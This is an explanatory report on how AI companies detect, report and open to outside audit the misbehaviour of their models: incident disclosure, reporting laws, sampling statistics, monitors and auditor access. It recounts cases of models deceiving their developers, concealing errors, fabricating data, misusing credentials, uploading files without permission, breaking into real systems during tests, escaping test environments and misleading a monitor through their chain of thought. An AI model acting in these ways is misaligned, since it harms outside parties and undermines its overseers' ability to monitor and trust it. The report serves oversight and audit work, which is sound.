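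Anthropic had kept the raw transcripts, so it could search them later. It had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the workers had written, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

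This is fairly reassuring, but the red-teaming transcripts deserved more attention. Anthropic says that a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Such a person's requests would look like everyone else's. If 30 randomly chosen transcripts contain nothing concerning, up to about one in ten of the 378 could still be concerning. Anthropic could have read all 378 in a few days.

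The company concluded that similar problems it does not know about are now more likely. Its previous risk report, published in February while the filters were still off, did not cover these platforms.

### What companies choose to report

The Axios article *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a process that OpenAI announced on 16 September 2026 for disclosing misbehaviour by its models. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment teams decide how to handle it. OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Cases that need a larger investigation, generally complex ones that involve other organisations, take longer. An employee who disagrees with a decision not to disclose can appeal to senior leadership.

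OpenAI published six cases at the same time:

- An unreleased model wrote instructions to ignore its developer into 27 of the summaries it keeps of its own work.
- During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models tried to conceal mistakes and invented missing historical data.
- A model searched public code for other people's API keys, then fabricated earnings figures when it couldn't find the real ones.
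- Models twice uploaded material to public file-hosting sites without asking the user.
- Models in separate training runs used an internal software store as a message board.
- Agents working together uploaded a workbook to public sites, although their instructions were to use only local files.

Two of the six incidents clearly happened in training, and Fried and Sabin do not identify an affected customer in any of them. The earliest happened in October 2025, so it took almost a year to become public.

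The process should reveal cases that OpenAI would previously have kept to itself, especially since OpenAI says it favours disclosure when it is unsure how much a case matters. The process still depends on an employee noticing something. Its deadlines could also distort trends. Cases that affect other organisations take longest to appear, so the most recent months will tend to look milder than they were.

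Ten days later, Mills (2026) reported in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* that there might be many more incidents. According to Mills's unnamed sources, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes, from both testing and real use, in which models had done things such as bypass guardrails, try to avoid monitors or hijack websites.

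The gap between six cases and tens of thousands does not prove that OpenAI was hiding severe incidents. The larger figure covers more than one company and includes failed attempts and tests meant to provoke misbehaviour, and most of the episodes caused no known harm. The larger figure is also plausible given how many tests companies run. Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of one set of runs, and at that rate 1.3 million runs would produce about 20,000 attempts. But the model could not complete those tests without escaping, so 1.5% is a poor guide to how often it would try to escape when customers use it. Mills does not say how many of the episodes came from real use, which is the number customers would most want.

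The reports also leave out much of what an investigator needs. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that public incident databases rely on voluntary reports, which usually omit sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought. They divide the possible causes of an incident into the system's design, the circumstances and the agent's errors. In the Lisbon case, the developer might have instructed the agent to treat a trip as a single booking, the booking site might have returned a misleading reply, or the agent might have misread the request. Each cause would need a different fix, and a one-page report that an agent cancelled a flight without permission would not show which fix to choose.

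### What the law requires companies to report

Two sets of legal duties are in force in December 2026. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines for those reports. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act starts on 1 January 2027, and according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), an Illinois law will also start that year.

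| | European Union | California | New York |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | Since August 2025 | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Examples of what triggers a report | Serious cybersecurity breach; serious harm to health | Death or injury after a developer loses control of a model | As in California |
| Usual deadline | 5 days for the breach, 15 for the harm to health | 15 days | 72 hours |
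| Who receives it | The EU's AI Office | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new state office |
| What the public sees | Companies need not publish the report | A yearly anonymised summary, starting in 2027 | Reports are exempt from public records law |

None of these laws would cover the Lisbon cancellation, even if it happened to 100,000 people. New York's law also counts harm from a "catastrophic risk". Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that this means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. California's law covers some cases where nobody is injured, if a model deceives its developer to get round monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but it excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour.

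The state laws apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so smaller models are exempt however badly they behave. It is also debatable how far the laws cover internal use, where many of the known incidents have happened. New York's form will include a question about whether an incident involved internal use. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its Californian and European duties, applies its risk processes to internal use only in some cases.

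New York's reporting deadline starts when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe one has, according to the statute on the New York State Senate's website. A company that monitors its models poorly will therefore have less to report than one that monitors them well. Regulators who rank companies by number of reports could end up punishing the more careful ones.

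Even the regulator will receive little detail about each incident. According to IRMI, which publishes guidance on insurance and risk, a New York report contains the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. It need not include a transcript or the number of runs from which the incident came. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange these confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. More officials could then compare incidents, but independent researchers still would not see the reports.

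Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, warn that if governments rely on voluntary reporting, some companies will tell them much more than others. A legal duty to report makes companies easier to compare, but if it covers only severe events, it biases the reports towards those events.

### How selective reporting creates a false picture

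Suppose a company's agents carry out a million tasks and misbehave in 10,000 of them. In 1,000 cases the result is severe, such as a lost database, and in 9,000 it is mild, such as an unwanted email. People report half of the severe cases and 5% of the mild ones, so outsiders are ten times as likely to hear about a severe case as a mild one.

| | Events | Reports | Events where the agent had full access to a computer | Reports where it had full access |
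| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severe | 1,000 | 500 | 800 | 400 |
| Mild | 9,000 | 450 | 1,800 | 90 |
| Total | 10,000 | 950 | 2,600 | 490 |

Severe events account for 53% of the reports but only 10% of all events. The reports also exaggerate how much misbehaviour comes from agents with full access to a computer, which account for 52% of the reports but only 26% of the events. A regulator relying on these reports might expect a ban on full access to prevent half of all misbehaviour, when it would prevent about a quarter at most. The ban might still be a good idea, since it could prevent up to 80% of the severe events.

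A change in reporting can also look like a change in behaviour. If the company made it easier to report mild events, so that 20% of them were reported, the total would rise from 950 reports to 2,300 even though the agents behaved as before. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that alerts a human whenever a model aggressively probes its test environment. Anthropic will probably record more probing as a result, even if its models don't do it more often.

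### Weighting the records

Statisticians have a standard correction for this kind of bias, which is to weight each record by one divided by its chance of inclusion. If the reported events had chances p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, then

estimated number of events = 1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + 1/p₃ + …

In the example, a severe event has a one in two chance of being reported, so each severe report stands for two events. Each mild report stands for 20. The 500 severe reports therefore represent 1,000 events and the 450 mild ones represent 9,000. The same weights give the correct figure for agents with full access: 400 × 2 + 90 × 20 = 2,600.

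The estimate matches the true total exactly because the example has exactly the expected number of reports. In practice the number of reports would vary a little by chance, and if people reported events independently, the estimate would usually fall within about 800 of the true total. The method is much less precise when each event has only a tiny chance of being found or reported. Anthropic's monitors examine only 0.02% of some internal traffic, so each event they find there would count as 5,000 in the estimate. If three events had occurred in that traffic, the estimate would almost certainly be zero, but if the monitors found even one of them, it would be at least 5,000.

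Weighting doesn't work unless analysts know how likely each kind of event was to be included. Suppose an outsider receives the 450 mild reports without knowing that people report 5% of mild events. If the share were 1%, the same reports would represent 45,000 events instead of 9,000, and the outsider couldn't tell from the reports which figure was right. The reporting rate is usually unknown for incident reports. In an account of automated tests on its models, Anthropic urges caution about its own estimates of how often each failure occurs for the same reason. Its search looked for interesting failures and adapted to each model as it went, so nobody can work out how likely it was to find any given failure.

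Weighting cannot correct for events that have no chance of appearing in the shared logs. If another 3,000 events had happened to customers whose logs the company never keeps, the estimate would still be 10,000, although the true total would be 13,000. An analyst could assume that those customers have the same problems as everyone else, but would have no data to test the assumption.

Both situations occur in OpenAI's research on ChatGPT conversations. AI models looked for conversations in which the user's mood had worsened and checked whether ChatGPT had caused it. These conversations were roughly twice as likely to contain a breach of OpenAI's rules for its models, so a sample made up only of them would exaggerate the overall rate. OpenAI could correct for this because it can count the conversations of each kind. But it searched only conversations whose users let it train on their data. Users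 who had opted out had no chance of being included, and they may use ChatGPT for more sensitive matters.

### A register of all runs

Medical journals began to require trial registration in 2005 so that companies could not hide trials whose results they disliked. An AI company could similarly keep a register with one line for every conversation or agent run. Each line would contain a number, the date, the model version, the type of customer, the tools the agent could use and whether the company had kept the text, but not the text itself.

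Outsiders would then know the total number of runs, and could see how many were missing from the logs and what kinds of customer the missing runs came from. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments ask companies for the total volume of use, which would be easier to supply but would not let an outsider check whether a particular run was missing.

A register would not show what happened in any run, and a company could leave some runs out. An auditor could catch large omissions by comparing the register with billing records, since companies usually charge developers for the amount of text their models process. This would work even for customers whose text the company never keeps, but not for staff use that nobody pays for, such as the case of the Anthropic employee whose agents deleted the jobs. The register would also omit runs of models that people download and use on their own computers.

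### Samples drawn by outsiders

With a register, an outsider could choose runs at random and require the company to produce them. Every run would have the same known chance of being chosen, so all could be weighted equally. If an outsider drew 10,000 of the million runs in the example, about 100 would contain misbehaviour, around ten of them severe. The outsider could then estimate the overall rate at between about 0.8% and 1.2%, and the sample would contain severe and mild events in roughly the right proportions.

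The outsider has to draw the runs after the register is complete, so that the company cannot tidy up the chosen runs in advance. If the company then fails to hand over 800 of the 10,000 runs, the outsider at least knows that 8% are missing. METR's investigators used the same principle when they checked OpenAI's transcripts against random messages from the agents' message board.

Random samples are bad at finding rare events. Something that happened three times in a million runs has only a 3% chance of appearing in a random sample of 10,000 of them. Incident reports are much better at finding severe events, because the victims often come forward, so outsiders need both random samples and incident reports.

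### Retention rules

A sample is of little use if the company has already deleted the text. Regulators could require companies to keep all logs for, say, six months, which would have covered the three months it took to discover Anthropic's earliest incident. But a thief or a court could then obtain much more private text.

It would cost less to keep a random 1% of conversations for a year and delete the rest on the normal schedule. Each conversation kept would count as 100 in estimates. Outsiders could then compare the flagged conversations in old logs with ordinary ones, though the sample would usually miss an event that happened only once.

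Companies also need to keep more than the conversation. Ezell and colleagues recommend that investigators have access to activity logs, documentation of the system and information about the agent's tools. Without the developer's instructions from that day, for example, an investigator may not be able to tell whether the Lisbon agent disobeyed them.

Retention rules don't help with events that nobody logged. Strict rules might also lead some customers to run downloadable models on their own computers, where outsiders would see even less.

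### Tamper-evident records

Outsiders also need to know that nobody has changed the records. A company can make changes detectable with a hash, a short code that a program computes from a piece of text. Changing even one letter produces a completely different code. If the program computes each entry's hash from both the entry and the previous hash, altering or removing one entry changes every later hash. The company could publish the latest hash each day, and anyone who later received the logs could recompute it and compare the two. The company could still delete a user's text on request and keep only the hash, but outsiders could then no longer check that entry.

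A hash chain protects an entry only after it has been added. Some agents in OpenAI's test wrote false entries into their own transcripts, and a chain would have preserved those entries if the agents had written them before the program computed the hash. The program therefore has to run on a system the agents cannot reach and take its information directly from the tools they use. A chain also cannot reveal an event that was never recorded in it. If Anthropic had kept a chain for its safety flags, it would have looked intact throughout the eleven months when the contractors' exchanges produced no flags.

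## How can rare harmful behaviour be found in hundreds of millions of transcripts?

Investigators can run a search that takes little compute over every transcript, have an AI model review whatever the search flags, and read a random sample of the rest. In 2026 Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, largely from testing and training, after a narrower review had missed one of four serious incidents. Even a very large random sample cannot rule out events that happen a few times in a hundred million, so investigators also have to search most closely where harm is most likely.

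### Anthropic's searches

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and by the next day it had found three incidents.

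In each incident, Claude's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden string. The prompt stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

| Model | Runs | What it did | Found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Broke into a real company with nearly the same name as its target and copied user data | July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database | July |
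| An internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into a company's application, then stopped when it realised the target was real | July |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into an outside party's machine after it had accidentally made its own task impossible and failed to abort it | August |

The July review relied on a search by AI agents, which missed a set of transcripts of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the gap in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and found the fourth incident in the missed transcripts. The incident had happened in January and gone unnoticed for about seven months.

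Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, the logs of agents that other agents had started, and many tests that had nothing to do with hacking. An automatic scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%). Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as severe.

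The seven harmful runs amount to about one in 69 million transcripts. In the July review, the rate was six in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The July reviewers had a much easier job because they started with the tests in which this kind of harm was possible. But this required knowing which tests those were, and their list was incomplete.

### What the wide search could have missed

A scan for web addresses finds only harm that involves the internet, so it might miss an agent that deleted a colleague's files or lied about its results.

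Claude's review could also have gone wrong, because the reasoning in a transcript can mislead an AI that reads it. When Anthropic tried one of its routine monitors on the Mythos 5 run, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. Mythos 5 had kept writing that its environment was simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought, the monitor flagged about half. In a related experiment, Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 the result of each action in isolation. These copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems, while Mythos 5 had clearly acknowledged this for about 1% during the original run.

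Removing the chain of thought from every transcript could make the monitor miss other incidents. The same monitor caught the internal research model's incident, but probably only because that model's chain of thought described the harm. Reviewing each transcript with and without the chain of thought would cost about twice as much but would probably have caught both incidents.

The wide search found all four known incidents, which is somewhat reassuring, but a search that catches only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. Anthropic also knew about these incidents when it designed the search. An outsider could set a harder test by planting 100 artificial incidents that the designers had never seen. If the search found all 100, it would probably catch at least 97% of similar incidents.

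### What a clean random sample proves

Investigators can estimate how much a search has missed by reading some of the transcripts it did not flag. If a behaviour occurs in a share p of transcripts, the chance that a random sample of n contains no examples is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If a behaviour occurs in a fraction p of transcripts, the chance that a random sample of n transcripts contains no cases is about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So if readers find no cases in n randomly chosen transcripts, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n.

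Anthropic's scan left about 472 million transcripts unflagged. If readers drew 300,000 of these at random and found nothing harmful, the rate could still be as high as one in 100,000, or about 4,700 harmful events. If they found one, the upper limit would rise to about 7,500. To rule out ten or more events, they would have to read about 122 million transcripts and find nothing harmful.

This calculation assumes that readers never miss anything. If they catch only a share s of the events in the transcripts they read, the limit becomes 3/(n × s). The sample sizes in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) fit this formula. The researchers looked for flaws in tests of AI agents, such as answers left where an agent could read them, and wanted to rule out flaws in 5% or more of a test's transcripts. They calculated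 that people who catch 80% of flaws would need to read about 75 transcripts with no flaws found, while an AI scanner that catches half would need about 120.

The scanners caught between 17% and 93% of the flaws that people had confirmed, depending on the model and the type of flaw. If a scanner that catches half of all harmful events found none in 300,000 transcripts, the full set could still contain up to about 9,400, or about 28,000 if the scanner catches only 17%.

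A company that reports finding no harmful behaviour should publish how many transcripts it searched, how it chose them and how often its search misses such behaviour. METR (2026) announced in August that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders, and promised details later. The announcement did not give the number of runs, so readers could not put an upper limit on the rate of such hacking.

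### Why false alarms bury rare events

Suppose a behaviour occurs in one transcript in a million, or 481 times in 481 million. A screen that catches 90% of the real cases and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary transcripts would produce about 4.8 million false alarms. The table shows what happens if investigators pass the flagged transcripts through more screens of the same quality.

| | Real cases left | False alarms left | Share of flags that are real |
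| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After one screen | 433 | 4,810,000 | 1 in 11,000 |
| After two | 390 | 48,100 | 1 in 124 |
| After three | 351 | 481 | 42% |

The third screen leaves 832 of the 4.8 million transcripts, few enough for a team to read. By then, the screens have also discarded 130 of the 481 real cases, so the investigators would have to correct for those when estimating the total.

The table also assumes, optimistically, that the screens make mistakes independently. Mohl and colleagues' scanners wrongly flagged almost every transcript from one hacking test because the test required agents to look for information they were not supposed to have. A similar scanner would probably make the same mistake, so adding it would remove few of these false alarms. It is better to combine different methods, as Anthropic did with a fixed search for web addresses followed by a model that could judge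 the context.

A false-alarm rate of 1% is also low for an AI model making difficult judgements. Mohl and colleagues' individual scanners wrongly flagged between 3% and 16% of sound transcripts. At 3%, a scanner would flag about 14 million of Anthropic's transcripts by mistake.

Anthropic had to find seven harmful runs among 9.2 million flagged transcripts, or about one in 1.3 million. If Claude had wrongly sent 0.1% of the harmless ones to human reviewers, they would have had about 9,200 to check. A stricter setting would have saved them time but made Claude more likely to discard a real incident. Human reviewers can also make mistakes. In an account of its training, Anthropic admits that staff sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms.

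### Reading suspicious records more heavily

Investigators can find more harmful behaviour with the same amount of reading if they divide the transcripts into groups and read a larger share of the suspicious groups, a method called stratified sampling. For example, if a million of the 472 million unflagged transcripts came from hacking tests and investigators could read 300,000 in all, they could read a larger share of the hacking-test transcripts than of the rest.

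| | Reading at random | Reading hacking tests more heavily |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hacking-test transcripts read | About 640 | 200,000 |
| Other transcripts read | About 299,400 | 100,000 |
| Average number of events found, if the hacking tests contain 100 | 0.06 | 20 |
| Upper limit on events elsewhere, if readers find none there | 4,700 | 14,100 |

Random reading would almost certainly miss all 100 events in the hacking tests, while reading more of those tests would find about 20. But this heavier reading leaves more uncertainty about everything else, because investigators read only a third as many of the other transcripts. Stratified sampling is therefore best for finding harm that investigators have some reason to expect. They can still estimate the overall rate by weighting each event according to its chance of selection.

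The gain depends on how well the groups separate harmful transcripts from harmless ones. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) picked out ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse, which only about doubled the chance of finding a breach of OpenAI's rules. Anthropic's scan for web addresses had a narrower purpose, and the harmful runs were about 52 times as common among the flagged transcripts as in the whole collection.

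But a user's mood can reveal harms that a scan for web addresses would miss. In one of Sheahan's cases, ChatGPT wrote a spreadsheet program that deleted entire rows, though the user may have wanted to clear only certain cells. The mistake became clear only when the user ran the program and complained that it had deleted all their data.

Stratified sampling also helps measure how good a screen is. Mohl and colleagues aimed to check 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each test for each type of flaw. They needed the unflagged ones to estimate how many flaws the scanners had missed. But they struggled to find the 100 confirmed flaws they wanted, and their estimates remained imprecise.

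Investigators should divide the transcripts into groups and read at least some from each, since their suspicions about where harmful behaviour occurs may be wrong. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) recommends grouping the records first, then sampling the most suspicious ones more heavily within each group. The grouping limits the damage if the suspicion scores are unreliable.

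### Forecasting rare behaviour from smaller samples

A developer can also estimate how often a model will misbehave before many people have used it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's method. The researchers take real ChatGPT conversations from users who let the company use their data, cut each one off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. AI graders then check the replies for 20 types of bad output, from sexual content to lying about using a tool. The share of replies with each type is the forecast of how often it will occur in real use.

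When the real rate of a problem changed at least 1.5-fold from one model to the next, the forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time. The predicted rates were typically within a factor of two to five of the real ones. But for GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had searched for something. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the test system and the real one, which they may be able to fix.

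The method is likely to miss very rare failures. With about 700,000 replies, the researchers expected to reliably detect a new type of misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least 0.003% of them, or about 20 replies. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest that stratified sampling might help.

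Outsiders can use the same approach without access to a company's logs. When the researchers replaced OpenAI's conversations with 100,000 from the public WildChat collection, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. That is accurate enough for a rough estimate of common problems in chat. The approach may not work for agents, because WildChat's older chats include few of the tasks that agents now do.

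Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate beyond the sample. They estimate the probability that each test query produces a harmful answer, even if the model has never given one. Let Q(n) be the probability of a harmful answer that only one query in n reaches or exceeds. They found that log(−log Q(n)), plotted against log n, tends to follow a straight line, so they fit the line to the ten riskiest queries in the sample and extend it.

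For example, suppose one query in 100 has at least a 0.01% chance of a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 0.1% chance. The line predicts a chance of about 0.6% for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 2% for the riskiest in 100,000. Before anyone has written a dangerous query, a developer could learn that somebody probably will.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for human misuse were within a factor of ten. But an AI model had written all the queries, and the smaller and larger sets came from the same source, whereas real users may change how they use a model after its release. Extrapolating from 300,000 transcripts to 481 million would also be a 1,600-fold jump, and the researchers say their tests covered jumps of up to about 1,000-fold.

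A third approach makes the harmful behaviour more common and then corrects for the change. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered the internal workings of five small open models so that they gave harmful answers more often. If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, it counts as one hundredth of a harmful answer. The estimates matched those from repeatedly questioning the original model, but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

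The correction fails if the altered model rarely produces a kind of harm that the original does produce. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that the few examples that appear then get very large weights, so the estimate can vary widely or miss the harm. Researchers also need access to the model's internal workings, which companies seldom give to outsiders. The method estimates how a model responds to a given query, so researchers still need deployment logs to learn how often people send such queries.

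### How medicine finds rare harms

The same arithmetic applies to drug trials. If 600 patients take a drug in a trial and none has liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as one in 200. Pooling 30 such trials lowers that limit to one in 6,000. This is one reason researchers pooled the trials of rosiglitazone, although even pooling did not settle whether the drug caused heart attacks.

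After approval, many more people take the drug, and regulators collect reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients and companies. Analysts look for harms that make up an unusually large share of one drug's reports compared with other drugs' reports. They can detect harms too rare for any trial to find but, as with AI incident reports, they can't calculate a rate. The reports are best at revealing harms that are unusual and obvious. A doctor who sees a young patient's liver fail soon after starting a new drug may well suspect the drug. But heart attacks are common in people with diabetes, so a doctor whose patient has one might not suspect rosiglitazone.

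The same is true of AI. A customer will notice if an agent deletes a database, but probably not if it gives slightly worse financial advice. Victims sometimes miss even a serious attack. When Anthropic announced its first three incidents, it had reached two of the three affected organisations. Neither had noticed anything, so an investigator who waited for incident reports would not have learned about either case.

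Investigators could pool random samples from several AI companies, much as medical researchers pool drug trials, to set a tighter limit on how common a rare harm is. If five companies each let outsiders read 300,000 randomly chosen conversations and none contained a certain harm, the upper limit on the average rate across the samples would be one in 500,000, compared with one in 100,000 for a single company's sample. But pooled trials usually test the same drug, while the companies' models differ. One company's model could have a much higher rate than the average, so investigators should also report each company's result separately.

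### Harms that no single transcript shows

Some misbehaviour is visible only when investigators read several transcripts together. In the case of the message board that METR studied at OpenAI, a single transcript might show an agent reading a message and copying a file, but not who wrote the message or what the other agents did with the file.

Opus 4.7 broke into the same company in all four runs. In the company's systems, it found user accounts with names like "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left. Grouping the transcripts by target would have shown that the test repeatedly sent agents to the same victim, whereas someone who read only one transcript might have concluded that a single agent had confused two similar names.

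Effects on users can build up in a similar way. Sheahan describes a conversation in which ChatGPT ended eight consecutive replies with much the same offer of further help, until the user told it to stop. A reader judging each reply separately would have found nothing wrong. More serious effects, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, may develop over months and many separate conversations. OpenAI's forecasting method would probably miss these effects because it grades a single reply.

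To study such effects, outsiders need to know which records belong together. The company could replace each user's account number with a random code that stays the same in every conversation. Each agent's transcript should identify the agent that started it and any files, computers or message boards it shared with others. Investigators also need accurate times to tell whether one agent wrote a message before another acted on it.

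A random sample of transcripts would miss most of these links. If investigators draw 1% of all transcripts, they have only a one in 10,000 chance of getting both halves of a given exchange between two agents. They should instead draw 1% of users or projects and take every transcript from each.

Conversations from the same user are not independent cases. Suppose investigators read 300,000 conversations from 3,000 users and find no user the chatbot has made dependent on it. The sample size is 3,000, so the true rate could still be one user in 1,000, which would be 800,000 people at a company with 800 million users.

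Linked records also carry a greater privacy risk, so the company should not share the list that connects codes to accounts. If the company deletes most conversations after 30 days, it will have no long histories to link unless it asks some users for permission to keep their conversations for a year or more. Users who agree might differ from those who refuse.

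## On what terms should outsiders get access, and who should decide?

When an AI company gives outsiders access, it usually decides what they see and what they may publish. Their findings would be easier to trust if an independent body drew the sample and settled disputes over redactions, and if a regulator could compel companies that refused to take part. No current arrangement includes all of this.

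The table compares five of them. A redaction right is a company's contractual power to remove material from an outside investigator's published report.

| Arrangement | Who picks the question | Who draws the data | Who may redact | Who pays | Who can end the access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR at OpenAI, August 2026 | Both, within OpenAI's limits | OpenAI, with checks by METR | OpenAI | METR, with free AI use | OpenAI |
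| METR at Anthropic, October 2026 terms | METR, for its own risk assessments | METR staff, using internal tools | Anthropic, within set categories | METR, with free AI use | Anthropic |
| YODA | The researcher | The researcher, from trials that companies list | The company alters the data before sharing | Companies fund the platform | The company can withdraw its trials |
| Accredited auditors (proposed) | Whoever sets the audit standard | The auditor | Depends on the contract | Probably the company | Probably the company, by changing auditor |
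| EU law on large platforms | The researcher, on topics the law allows | The platform, to the researcher's specification | Nobody edits the findings, but the platform can contest the request | The researcher's funder | A national regulator |

### METR's terms with OpenAI and Anthropic

METR's contracts are the best-documented examples of access by invitation. In its pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026, METR let any company withdraw partway through or redact non-public information. For the Hugging Face investigation in August, OpenAI chose the dates, ruled out questions about its own response and limited how much of the agents' reasoning METR could quote.

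Anthropic's redactions varied greatly over the year. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), there were five in March, and they did little to reduce the public's understanding. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But they had seen only Anthropic's internal risk report, a version of which the company also published.

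On 15 October Anthropic announced much deeper access for six METR employees, who received company laptops, desks and the use of internal tools, roughly matching the access of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require redactions within predefined categories, and decides what falls within them. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) gives customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture as examples of what can be redacted. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

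Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. Those examiners work for a regulator and a bank cannot remove them, whereas Anthropic can choose its evaluators. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that in September the company declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing.

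### What Anthropic redacted in November

On 5 November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for 11 weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR still lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models.

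In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR reports that Anthropic's stated aim was to keep its confidential information from helping competitors move faster.

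Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, whereas three weeks earlier it had announced much narrower categories for redaction. The work had begun in August, which may explain the difference. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, though METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

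The missing evidence matters because, as METR acknowledges, much of it had several plausible interpretations. Two teams given the same data on Medtronic's bone-growth protein reported main results that differed enough to leave surgeons with different impressions. Another team might have interpreted Anthropic's data differently from METR, but nobody outside can check.

The UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked Anthropic for the full report on 27 November. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, writing that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

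The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but argued that this was no reason to withhold it from a parliamentary committee.

Byrne is right that a reason to hide something from competitors is not automatically a reason to hide it from Parliament. But every extra copy adds some risk of a leak, and most MPs would struggle to judge the technical evidence. The committee could instead appoint a few specialists to read the evidence at Anthropic's offices and report whether it supports METR's conclusions.

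### Is METR independent?

Critics of the Hugging Face investigation argue that OpenAI had too much control over it for it to count as independent. OpenAI chose the investigators, set the limits of their work and could cut passages from their report. The investigators also had a reason to avoid offending OpenAI, because it could decline to invite them next time. OpenAI could still take public credit for submitting to outside scrutiny. Some critics want AI investigators to have powers like those of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes under federal law and publishes its own conclusions.

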